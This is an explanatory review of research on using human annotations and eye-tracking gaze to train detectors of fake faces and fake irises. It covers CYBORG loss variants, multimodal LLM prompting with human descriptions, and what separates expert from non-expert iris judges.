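CYBORG's loss has a loophole that Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, try to close. A network that chooses between "real" and "fake" has an activation map for each. Let t be the map for the right answer and f the map for the wrong one, before rescaling. The decision depends only on the difference t − f. If the network adds the same pattern q to both maps, then

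(t + q) − (f + q) = t − f

and its answer does not change. But the loss compares people's marks with the map for only one class, so a suitable q can make that map look human while the network relies on the same evidence as before. Piland and colleagues show that this can happen by training networks whose maps point to the edges of the image.

They tried three remedies. With h as the human map, "difference" training matches t − f to h. "Per-class" training matches t to h and f to the inverse of h. "Contrast" training matches t to h and f to the inverse of t, which leaves the network freer to depart from the marks. They compared AUC with CYBORG's original method over ten runs:

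| Training | Faces | Irises | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYBORG | 0.602 | 0.786 | 0.866 |
| Difference | 0.651 | 0.770 | 0.857 |
| Per-class | 0.651 | 0.752 | 0.856 |
| Contrast | 0.609 | 0.790 | 0.855 |

The five-point gain on faces did not hold for every generator. Difference training raised AUC by 7 to 9 points on the four StyleGAN generators, one of which had supplied training images, but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on ProGAN and StarGAN. On irises, contrast training did better for all seven kinds of fake, but by at most 0.006, far less than the variation between runs. None of the remedies helped on X-rays, where the test data resembled the training data.

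If the loophole were the main limit on CYBORG's performance, closing it should have helped in more cases. Settings may matter as much as the choice of maps. After tuning, the same architecture trained with CYBORG on the same faces reached 0.714 in the 2024 study, well above any of the face results here.

### Fake irises and the skill of the annotators

Attackers may try to fool an iris scanner with a printed photograph, a glass eye, a patterned contact lens or a dead person's eye. *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience* (Piland, Dowling and colleagues, 2026) reports people's errors alongside those of a network trained on human marks but never on the kind of fake in the test. People missed 16% of dead eyes and 6% of printed contact lenses, while the network missed 90% and 99%. People therefore seem to know something about unfamiliar fakes that the network has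 not learned. But they also rejected 44% of genuine eyes, while the network rejected none, so some of their success comes from rejecting eyes too readily.

Human descriptions can also lead a model to reject genuine eyes. Piland and colleagues added people's spoken descriptions of example irises to the prompts of general-purpose models. With a detailed prompt, Llama 3.2 missed far fewer fakes, but the share of genuine eyes it rejected rose from 5% to 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with a short prompt. The share of dead eyes it missed fell from 83% to 40%, while it rejected only 3% of genuine eyes. These results show that human cues can be informative, but not that they help with new kinds of attack, because the descriptions covered every kind of fake in the test.

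*VISER* (Dowling, Piland and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, leaving one kind of fake out of training each time. With the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine eyes, networks trained with labels alone accepted 77.8% of fakes on average. Adding the hand marks that had worked in 2024 raised this slightly, to between 78.9% and 80.3%, and adding outlines of the iris also raised it slightly. Maps of people's gaze lowered it to between 67.1% and 69.5%. The best version used only gaze from before people gave their first answer and left out stray fixations.

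The hand marks may have failed because this test differs more from the training data than the 2024 one did, or because it allows so few false alarms. Gaze maps are also more spread out, but blurring the hand marks to the same entropy did not make them useful. However, Dowling and colleagues report no run with shuffled gaze. Results also varied widely between kinds of fake. With the best gaze maps, the share of printed photographs that got through fell from 55% to 19%, while the share of printed contact lenses rose from 23% to 39%, though that rise was not statistically significant.

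The instructions for the hand marks are another possible cause. Annotators had to highlight at least five regions per iris. Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka (2025) point out in *AutoSIGHT* that someone who had based their decision on only two regions would have had to mark three more that they hadn't used. They also argue that pooling marks from annotators of different skill forces a model to rely on features that an expert would have dismissed.

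To study expertise, the researchers tracked people's eyes while each person judged 54 irises. The experts, who researched fake irises or eye disease, got 46 right on average, and the non-experts got 38. Experts looked at more places, spent less time on each, and moved their eyes shorter distances between them. A network given only such eye movements distinguished experts from non-experts with an AUC of 0.751 from five seconds of viewing before the first answer, and 0.831 from thirty seconds of the whole session. These figures are based on six experts, with one expert and one non-expert in each test, and the results varied greatly between tests. The best non-experts also outscored the weakest expert, so job title is only a rough guide to whose marks to trust.

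Dowling and colleagues suggest using such a network to select expert gaze for training, but they did not try it. The gaze maps that later improved detection in *VISER* averaged experts' and non-experts' gaze, so mixed skill did not prevent a gain. Training one set of networks on the experts' maps and another on an equal number of non-experts' maps of the same images would show whether mixed skill reduced the gain. This comparison would have at most 324 expert maps, because only six experts took part and each saw 54 images.
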